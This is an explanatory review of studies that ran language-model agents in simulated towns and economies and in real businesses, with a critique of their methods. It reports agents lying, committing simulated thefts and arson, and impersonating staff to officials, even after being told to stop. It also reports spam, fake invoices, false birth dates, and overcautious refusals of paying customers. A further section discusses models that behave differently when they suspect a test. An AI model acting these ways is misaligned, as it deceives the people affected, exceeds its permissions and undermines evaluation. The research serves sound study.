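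In another nine runs, the program gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. They still held 96.7% of the money 311 hourly steps later. Their extra purchases averaged 200 rupees, or 4% of the gift, an amount statistically indistinguishable from zero. People typically spend 20–50% of a windfall.

This comparison is unusually clean because both groups lived in the same town and faced the same prices. But the agents may have had little to spend the money on, since food is the only purchase among the economic actions that Regmi and colleagues list, and an agent that has eaten has no reason to buy more. Estimates for people also usually cover months, while this one covers two weeks.

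An exact ledger shows where the money went, but it doesn't make agents respond to money as people do. The simulated town is therefore a poor guide to how more tourists would affect the real Pokhara. It is more useful for finding out which of their powers agents use without being reminded.

### Replacing the model and removing memory

Regmi and colleagues also changed one part of the town at a time. They paired runs with the same *seed*, the number that determines a simulation's random events. When they replaced the model Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, each of the eight outcomes they compared changed in the same direction in all nine pairs. Median wealth fell by 23%, and 62% more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another.

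Failed economic actions also more than doubled. Frequent failures to complete a purchase or start a shift will change how wealth is distributed in a town, whatever its agents prefer. The effect of changing the model therefore combines differences in judgment with differences in how reliably the models carry out actions. It was also measured with only one pair of models.

Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on any economic outcome. This is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter, because with only six pairs, a result could be statistically significant only if all six changed in the same direction. Agents that had the tools each used them only about once a day, so removing the tools took away little memory.

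As a further check, Regmi and colleagues rearranged the agents' assigned places, which should have made no difference. They report that it made none, but two of the eight outcomes changed in all six pairs, including a 15.5% drop in failed economic actions. The 110% rise after the change of model is far larger, so it is unlikely to be a similar chance effect.

The agents in the town hardly socialized. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the program limits how many conversations an agent can be in at once. Nearly 98% of attempts to leave a conversation failed too, which may have kept agents at the limit. The experiment can't show how agents would influence each other if they could talk freely.

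### Taxes and elections

The Pokhara town has no government, whereas Karten and colleagues' LLM Economist has little else. Its 100 workers have skills based on American census data and personas such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. A planner, running on the same small model, can change the rate in each of seven tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points a year. Its goal is to maximize social welfare, which the researchers define as

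$$\text{SWF} = \sum_i \frac{u_i}{z_i},$$

where $u_i$ is worker $i$'s utility and $z_i$ its income before tax. Dividing by income gives low earners more weight. In the version with personas, a worker's utility also drops by a fixed amount when the model playing that worker judges that it is dissatisfied with its taxes.

Social welfare was 93% higher under the planner's taxes than under the actual American rates for 2024, and 114% higher under a schedule that the researchers tuned by trying small changes, following Saez's approach. Saez's formula also beat the planner in a simpler version with three brackets and no personas. The paper's abstract says that the planner improves on Saez's solutions, but these results show the opposite. The search for Saez's schedule started from the planner's solution, so the two methods weren't independent.

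The welfare measure can rise when a worker becomes worse off, because taxes affect the incomes that determine the weights. Suppose a worker earns 200 coins and has a utility of 100, which adds 0.5 to social welfare. If a higher tax makes the worker cut its hours, so that it earns 100 coins and has a utility of 80, its contribution rises to 0.8. A 93% gain in social welfare therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers were much better off.

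Unlike in the AI Economist, only the prompts changed, and the program did some of the workers' reasoning for them. One prompt includes the hint that "decreasing labor decreased utility" and that the worker should therefore work more. A worker that follows such hints will adapt well, but partly because of what the prompt writer supplied. The model still mattered, since replacing Llama 3.1 8B with GPT-4o raised welfare from 90.0% to 98.2% of the best attainable.

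The planner also did better with a longer tax year, reaching 90.0% of the best attainable welfare with 128 steps between tax changes but only 62.3% with 8. Workers need time to adjust to a tax before the planner can measure how well it works.

Karten and colleagues show two runs of the version with elections, one with three workers and one with 100. In the small run, two workers repeatedly voted each other into the planner's job, and the third ended up about 25% worse off than the other two. The researchers call this a "tyranny of the masses", but any two self-interested voters out of three could do the same. In the large run, the planner lost office almost every year. Welfare jumped when a new planner had a good policy and drifted when it had a bad one. One run of each size can't show whether elections raise welfare on average.

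### Fifteen days in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town that combines money, social life and self-government. Emergence AI built the town and ran it for 15 days in real time, with New York's weather and live news. Ten agents with roles such as "conflict mediator" move between more than 40 places. They have over 120 tools, including ones for writing blog posts and setting fire to buildings, and they keep long-term memories, diaries and records of their relationships.

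Each agent's energy falls constantly, and recharging it costs credits. Agents start with three credits and earn more mainly by presenting their achievements and winning the others' votes. An agent dies if its energy reaches zero or if the others vote to remove it. A proposal can amend the constitution, add a tool, or create or remove an agent, and it needs the support of 70% of all agents to pass.

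The researchers ran the town with four different models and with a mixture of them. Most of the offense counts in the table come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web page about the project.

| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | Punches, thefts and arsons | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 |
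| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within 4 days | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 on the web page, 237 in the paper | 15 |

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favor. Emergence AI interprets this as a lack of real dissent, but a proposal passes as soon as six agents besides its author support it, and proposals received 5.7 votes on average. Voting therefore probably ended before the other three agents had voted, so we can tell little from the 98% figure about whether they agreed.

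Akkil and colleagues ran each version "several times" but don't give the number. They say the general outcomes were consistent, but they publish figures from only one representative run of each version, so every comparison in the table is between single runs. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and say the results are not a ranking of the models. Press coverage ranked them anyway, with Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, calling Claude "the safest" and reporting that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct".

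### What the logs record

A "crime" in this study is a successful use of the punching, stealing or arson tool. The town's rules forbid all three acts, but the prompt encourages some of them. According to the prompt, agents need influence and can regain it by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", such as punching. The conflict mediator's role includes "physical confrontations", and the arson tool is for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Agents could report offenses at a police station, but nothing happened to the offenders.

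An agent that throws a punch may therefore be playing its role or raising a score, at no legal risk. This makes the totals poor estimates of how often any of the models would break rules in a setting that didn't encourage it. It doesn't explain the differences between models, though, because Claude's agents had the same prompts and committed no offenses.

"Extinct" can also be misleading. Agents die only when they run out of energy or lose a vote, so violence did not directly kill Grok's agents. It may have contributed, since an agent needs credits and has to be at home to recharge. There was almost no violence among GPT-5-mini's agents, who died because they neglected to keep themselves alive.

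In one case, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. In its diary, it described this as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Emergence AI calls the event "self-termination", and the Live Science headline *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* uses the stronger term "self-destruction". The log contains a vote and a diary entry. Calling this suicide requires assuming that the model understood the vote as its own death and wanted to die. The prompt includes an instruction for agents to keep a diary and record "existential truths" about themselves, so such dramatic writing is unsurprising.

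Akkil and colleagues handled lies more carefully than offenses. They had a model flag suspicious statements, then compared each one with records of credits, votes and actions. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 flagged statements were deceptive. Some of the others were truthful complaints about thefts.

Claude's town had the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent asked for help and claimed to have no credits when it had some. Grok's town had four, but its agents lived for about four days and Claude's lived for the full 15, so both towns averaged roughly one lie a day. A lie told to five agents also counts as five lies.

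### When models share a town

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 offenses in the paper's count. Offenses made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions, down from 4.6% in their own town. The two Claude agents committed three offenses in 8,168 actions, compared with none in Claude's own town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it.

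One agent, Kade, committed all three of Claude's offenses. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Kade may have adopted the town's norms, but retaliation is a simpler explanation. No agent in the all-Claude town burned down homes, so we don't know how its agents would have responded to arson. Researchers could find out by adding one scripted arsonist to that town.

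The change in Grok's behavior is larger, but it could also come from the roles its agents played. In the mixed town, each role was played by only one model. Grok's agents were the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist, while its rate of 4.6% comes from a town where it played all ten roles. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would be fairer. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would be better still, because it would separate the effect of the model from that of the role.

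### Rebuilding the most violent town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, recreated the Grok town from the published prompts and logs, because the original software isn't public. They ran it 79 times across four studies and published the plan for each in advance. Runs with identical rules varied widely. In one study, a single agent committed 86–100% of all crimes, which the researchers attribute to its prompt. Some of the violence that people blame on Grok may therefore come from one character's prompt. Giving that prompt to another model, and a milder version of it to Grok, would show how much.

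The researchers also added law enforcement. In one version, the program blocked forbidden actions, so none of the 341 attempted crimes succeeded. This shows that the software works, but not that the agents became more peaceful.

In another version, the program punished offenders after their crimes. The worst offender received 54 of the 57 punishments and kept offending. The median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, and offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them. Penalties worked much better on the firms in *Institutional AI*, which received a notice every round explaining how to regain their good standing. Clearer feedback may be part of the reason, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

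Better evidence may have reduced crime slightly. Victims could prove 92% of their reports from a tamper-proof record of all actions, compared with 42% from witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable almost one time in five. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the record-keeping system they tested, so an independent test would be valuable.

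### Finding the cause

Detailed simulated towns are hard to repeat exactly. Nobody can rerun Emergence World's original news feed unless the researchers saved it, and companies eventually withdraw the models. Long runs also leave less computing time for repeats. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 runs per condition but ran nine, partly so that each could last two weeks instead of one. The longer runs were useful because wealth ranks in their town change slowly.

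The layout of a prompt can change the outcome of a simulation. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and varied only how the prompt presented the same persona. Over 30 paired runs, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with one format and 23.0% with another. Against scripted opponents, the same change shifted cooperation by about 27 percentage points on average, so the agents' reactions to each other greatly amplified the effect of the format. With a DeepSeek model, playing against a copy of itself reduced the effect.

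Designers of simulated towns make many more choices of this kind, because the prompts contain personas, memories, needs and maps. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that, unless researchers check how these choices affect results, a simulated outcome may reflect arbitrary choices rather than a real social process.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference could be due to chance. If Grok's and Claude's towns each collapsed half the time, a single run of each would still show Grok's collapsing and Claude's surviving one time in four. Three runs of each would all show this pattern only one time in 64. It therefore matters a great deal how many runs "several times" means for Emergence World. *ODD+LLM* (2026), a reporting checklist for such simulations, includes the number of runs and distinguishes papers that report a single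 run from papers that never give a number.

A control also needs repeated runs, because its results vary by chance. *SocioVerse2* (2026) compares language model agents with traditional rule-based agents on ten social simulations, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement with the rule-based average. The best language model scored 0.900. Individual runs of the rule-based agents scored only about 0.01 higher, so the model's distance from 1 is not by itself evidence of a sizable error. The other two models scored 0.898 and 0.885 with three runs per task, so these scores are weak grounds for ranking the models.

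Experiments are most informative when they both change the model and remove a mechanism. *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 households, a pizza restaurant, a shop and a social network. In the full version, the program calculates each agent's stress from hunger, tiredness, money troubles and crowding. Pizza sales rose with the number of posts about pizza but gradually leveled off. This pattern appeared with all four models, in ten runs each, and disappeared with all of them when the researchers removed the stress scores. The leveling off therefore depends on the stress scores rather than on any one model's behavior. However, the designers wrote the formulas for stress, including the one for crowding, so they partly built in the result.

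Experiments like this are practical because the town is small and a run covers only nine simulated days. In a larger town, researchers could save the state shortly before an important event and restart from there many times with one change, as Tran and Yu did in their pricing audits. For example, researchers could restart the mixed town just before Flora burned down Kade's home a second time, and prevent the fire in half of the runs. If Kade stole from Flora only in runs with the fire, retaliation would be the better explanation. If it stole equally often in both cases, the influence of the other agents would be more plausible.

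## Whether behaviour in a simulated economy carries over to real ones

Researchers can restart a simulated town to find out why an agent stole, but restarting it doesn't show whether the same model would steal from a real shop. Andon Labs and others have begun to investigate that question by giving agents real money. Real customers and suppliers do things that no designer anticipated, and mistakes have real consequences. But researchers lose much of what makes simulations useful, because they can't rerun the same week with one rule changed and can afford few repeats.

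### Fifteen real businesses

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on November 30, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each invented and ran five businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business started with \$1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser and e-mail. The agents could not send unsolicited sales messages. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

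After 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$0 | \$89 | \$18 and \$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$698 | \$203 | \$95 and \$503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$128 | \$256 | \$130 and \$311 |

Astra had the smallest average loss without selling anything. It spent an average of only \$65 per business on advertising, would not agree to websites' terms of service for any of them, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers.

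A business that did nothing would have beaten all fifteen. In Vending-Bench, an idle agent loses \$2 a day, and customers come to the machine without advertising. The real trial therefore rewarded caution much more than the simulation does. After three days, a model that had paid for advertising would look worse than one that never started, even if its business would have made money in the second month.

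The short duration may explain much of the loss. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, turned \$500 into \$15,515 in a simulated year, an average gain of about \$41 a day. At that rate it would have made \$132 in 77 hours, and it would probably have spent part of that time waiting for its first delivery.

Fable's businesses came closer to breaking even than their losses suggest. They spent about \$1,710 in total, and 1.7% of people who clicked on their advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average sale, they would have taken in about \$1,640. This fits Andon Labs' conclusion that models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. However, the published losses leave out the cost of running the models.

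The ranking of the top two models is also uncertain. The Fable business lost more in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of a Fable business with an Astra business, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten if the models were equally good.

Neon was the most independent of the three models and the least truthful. It entered invented birth dates on two sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". It behaved better than its predecessor, Fable 5, which invented a supplier's quote in Vending-Bench, but a false birth date on an official-looking form may be a more obvious lie than a bluff in a negotiation.

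### Vending machines and a café

Anthropic's office shop matches the simulation more closely, because the agent had a similar job and instructions. Anthropic used almost the same words as the Vending-Bench 2 prompt to tell it to generate profits by stocking a vending machine with popular products from wholesalers. People at Andon Labs restocked the machine for an hourly fee.

The shop lost money in its first phase. Anthropic reports that the agent, a version of Claude, once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes another machine that went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded its agent to give away all its stock. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this susceptibility to persuasion, because its customers follow formulas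 and cannot argue for a discount.

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests. Andon Labs used this experience to design Vending-Bench 2, adding suppliers that cheat, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The simulation resembles the real machines partly because its designers changed it to match them. But its main opponents are suppliers, while the best-known losses at the real machines came from customers.

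The real machines seem to have improved. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months the vending business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and that after a year he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no figures in those remarks, and he isn't a neutral judge, because his company also runs a platform for autonomous businesses. Customers in an AI company's office may also be unusually willing to buy from an AI.

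Andon Labs' café in Stockholm had a harder start. It opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of \$21,000 and an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini and directs human staff through a messaging service. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within about four weeks the café had spent over \$16,000 and sold \$5,700 worth of food and drink. Some of the spending was for setting up the café. Mona did this well, arranging electricity and internet, advertising jobs and obtaining a permit for outdoor seating.

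Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. It ordered too much bread on some days and too late for the staff to make sandwiches on others. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspects this happened because old orders dropped out of Mona's context window. Andon Labs had suggested a similar cause for Opus 4.8's poor results in Vending-Bench, so the simulation may have revealed a real weakness.

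Mona also deceived people outside the company. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it wrote again under a different employee's name. Its reasoning assumed that real officials would read the e-mails, so it doesn't seem to have excused the deception by supposing that nobody was real.

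### Agents told to make as much money as possible

Other developers gave agents fewer restrictions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received \$300, an unlocked computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours, they sent 2,797 spam e-mails and earned nothing.

One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many messages that its e-mail providers blocked them. It then invoiced strangers for over \$12,000 of work it had never done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices. Another, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted e-mails. Most of the agents slept most of the time, one of them for over 40 hours in a row.

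The agents used about \$2,800 of computing, or \$400 each. An agent that doubled its \$300 in three days would still have lost money overall. Vending-Bench also leaves the cost of computing out of its balances.

An earlier trial tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten Opus 5 in the competitive version of Vending-Bench. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Bottleneck Labs gave the model a working phone app and told it to "Grow this business as much as possible, now." In 24 hours, it made some useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It lied and sent spam, and the number of users rose from 61 to 66 without any new revenue. Vending-Bench had not tested whether the model could find customers, because a vending machine's customers arrive on their own.

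### What recurred outside the simulations

| Conduct in simulated businesses | In the real trials | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to gain an advantage | invoices for work never done, borrowed names, false birth dates | simulated lies mostly concerned suppliers' prices |
| Losing track of earlier orders | oversupply and missing bread at the café | one café, with one model |
| Falling for bad deals | stock sold at a loss or given away | simulated customers cannot persuade the agent |
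| Withholding refunds | not reported | very few sales, and a rule requiring easy refunds in the December trial |
| Joining cartels and breaking truces | not reported | little or no direct competition between agents |
| Making a profit | reported for the office machines, but not for the short trials | the short trials lasted one to three days |

The absence of cartels is weak evidence of better conduct, because the businesses sold different things. Agents running competing vending machines can agree on the price of water, but a business that sells funeral programs gains nothing from fixing prices with one that sells permit reports. Stronger evidence would require a trial in which several agents sell the same goods to the same customers.

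Andon Labs prohibited unsolicited sales messages, which may explain why its December trial produced no reports of mass spam. Bottleneck Labs simply told its agents to make money. But the two trials also used different models and tools. Running the same models with and without the prohibition would show how much it helped.

Like the Vending-Bench transcripts, all these accounts describe striking incidents but don't give the number of ordinary messages and decisions around them. We can conclude that some models deceive people when real money is involved, but we can't tell whether they do so just as often as in a simulation or less often.

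### A model that had read about its test

A model may have detailed information about the simulation it is tested in. 新智元 reports that during its simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, Fable 5.2 recalled the paper about the simulation, including that each product has a reference price, base sales and a set sensitivity to price. The model treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, and suspected that its trading partners weren't real.

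Many of these suspicions were reasonable. Andon Labs warns in its public description of the test that suppliers may cheat or go out of business and that customers may demand refunds. A small first order is a sensible precaution against a supplier that might not deliver. But Fable 5.2 kept to small orders and bargained weakly, which contributed to its twelfth place. Andon Labs considers this timidity only part of the explanation, and the model also had trouble remembering what it had done.

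In the real trial, Fable 5.2 spent about \$340 per business, nearly four times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra. This is consistent with suspicion of a test having made Fable 5.2 timid in the simulation, but buying advertisements is a different decision from buying stock. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test in the real trial, since an instruction to invent a business in three days could look like one. Comparing how often its reasoning mentioned tests in the two settings would help show whether suspicion explains the difference in its behaviour.

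Recognising the simulation could also raise a model's score. A model that remembers how the program calculates demand could use the formula to choose better prices, and its score would then overstate its skill at business. Andon Labs could measure the effect by giving half the runs products, names and demand formulas that it has never published.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested also complicates tests of conduct. The model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to this suspicion, because the model may suspect a test without mentioning it, or consider the possibility and then reject it.

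The problem for interpretation is easy to express. Let $s$ be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, $m_1$ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and $m_0$ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

$$m = s\,m_1 + (1-s)\,m_0.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3 of 100 runs and suspects a test in 96. If all three incidents happened in the four runs without suspicion, the misbehaviour rate in those runs, $m_0$, is 75%. If none did, $m_0$ is zero. The overall rate is 3% in both cases, but in the first case the model would be far more dangerous in a real business that it didn't take for a test.

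To measure how suspicion of a test affects behaviour, researchers would have to vary the clues that the model is being tested at random while keeping the temptation to misbehave the same. Comparing runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't could mislead, because an unusually tempting situation may make a model both more suspicious and more likely to misbehave. The situation could then cause a difference that looks like an effect of suspicion.

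### Why suspicion can improve or worsen conduct

The effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested probably depends on what it thinks the test measures. A model that expects researchers to grade its honesty has a reason to be honest, regardless of how it would act unobserved. If the model instead expects them to look only at its bank balance, as the Vending-Bench prompt says they will, it may treat lying as an acceptable move in a game.

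A model may reason that no real person can be harmed in a simulation, as Andon Labs found when Fable 5 considered skipping a refund. If that was its actual reason, it would treat real customers better than simulated ones. But a model can also use the simulation as an excuse for something it would have done anyway, and then it might treat real customers no better.

According to TechFeed, Petersson says nobody has established that models can tell a benchmark from real operations as reliably as people can tell a video game from life. Misconduct in a simulation might therefore carry over to real operations, even though many people who rob banks in video games would never do so in reality. Models also sometimes treat a simulation as real. Latent Space, in an interview with Andon Labs' founders, mentions a Claude model that tried to call the FBI over a vending machine's \$2 daily charge, which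 suggests that it had not firmly identified the setting as simulated.

Mistaking a real system for a simulation would be more dangerous. Suppose a developer tells a trading agent that it is in a simulation but accidentally connects it to real accounts. The agent could then withhold real refunds for the same reason that Fable 5 considered withholding simulated ones. It is therefore little reassurance that a model misbehaves only in simulations, because this depends on the model knowing whether it is in one.

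Real trials reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. The customers in Andon Labs' December trial were real, but the agents were still taking part in a benchmark, and a model that behaved well might have done so because it expected researchers to read its messages. Such trials still provide good evidence of what a model will do to real people under those conditions, including the false statements it makes even when it has good reason to expect researchers to read them.

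### Whether trained conduct would persist

A model trained in a simulated economy may not behave the same way in a real one, even though the changes to its weights persist. Training adjusts how the model responds to histories like those it encountered in the simulation. If those histories contain invented company names, formula-driven customers and a fixed final day, the model may learn behaviour that is specific to settings with those features.

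Suppose a model earns more in training by inventing competing quotes. It could learn at least three different lessons from this, and each would lead it to behave differently after training.

| Lesson learned | Expected conduct outside the simulation |
|---|---|
| Bluff when bargaining with suppliers | invents quotes for real suppliers, but is otherwise honest |
| Lie when nobody can check | may also mislead its own employer |
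| In simulations, only the balance counts | honest in real work, as long as it recognizes that the work is real |

The simulated profits would look the same in all three cases. The same problem applies to good conduct, since a model rewarded for honest sales could learn to value honesty or could learn only what the simulated inspector checks.

Evidence from simulated markets suggests that models learn rather narrowly. Tran and Yu's small model kept adding the same markup when all money amounts became ten times larger. Hsing and colleagues found much broader transfer, from a team game to a world of trading agents. However, they trained their model on written arguments for cooperating, not on market rewards, and both settings were simulated.

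Anthropic's research suggests that the choice of training material might affect whether behaviour carries over to new settings. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though they had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas themselves. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test scores but not its results in separate audits.

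Rewarding a model for honest sales in one used-car market resembles this last method. *Agent Bazaar* measured the rise in its alignment score in the same two kinds of market that the model had practiced in. The result from Kutasov and colleagues gives reason to doubt that such a gain would extend to a delivery business or a real shop, though the effects of training on profits may not generalize in the same way as those of training on ethical dilemmas. A developer could add training in which the model explains to a shopkeeper why buyers should hear about a car's faults, and then test whether the model discloses faults when it sells something else.

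### Tests that would measure the difference

The most useful missing test would run the same model in a simulated shop and a real one, with the same prompt, products and supplier terms. Andon Labs already runs both kinds of shop. It could measure the share of supplier negotiations in which the agent makes a false statement while the correct figure is in its context window. If the rate were 10% in the simulation and 5% in reality, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 430 negotiations in each setting, assuming they were independent. A handful of shops could collect that many over several months, but a 77-hour trial would be too short.

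A second test would check whether the models that lie most in a simulation also lie most in real businesses. TechRepublic rightly notes that Opus 5's simulated misconduct doesn't prove that it would act the same way in a live business. But a simulation could still be useful if it ranked models correctly by how much they lie, even if the rates differed. The test would need perhaps a dozen models in both settings, under the same rules. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.2 have now worked in both, but the real businesses were so unlike a vending machine that the results are little help in checking the ranking.

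Testing whether the effects of training persist outside the simulation would take a third design. *Agent Bazaar* tested its trained sellers only in simulated markets, as did Tran and Yu. A developer could train one copy of a model on profit alone and another on profit with penalties for false statements, and leave a third untrained. All three would handle small real purchases, with a person approving each payment, and do unrelated office work in which a lie would be convenient. If the first copy lied more than the others to suppliers but not in the office work, it would probably have learned a bargaining tactic. If it lied more in both, training it to trade would have made it less honest in general.
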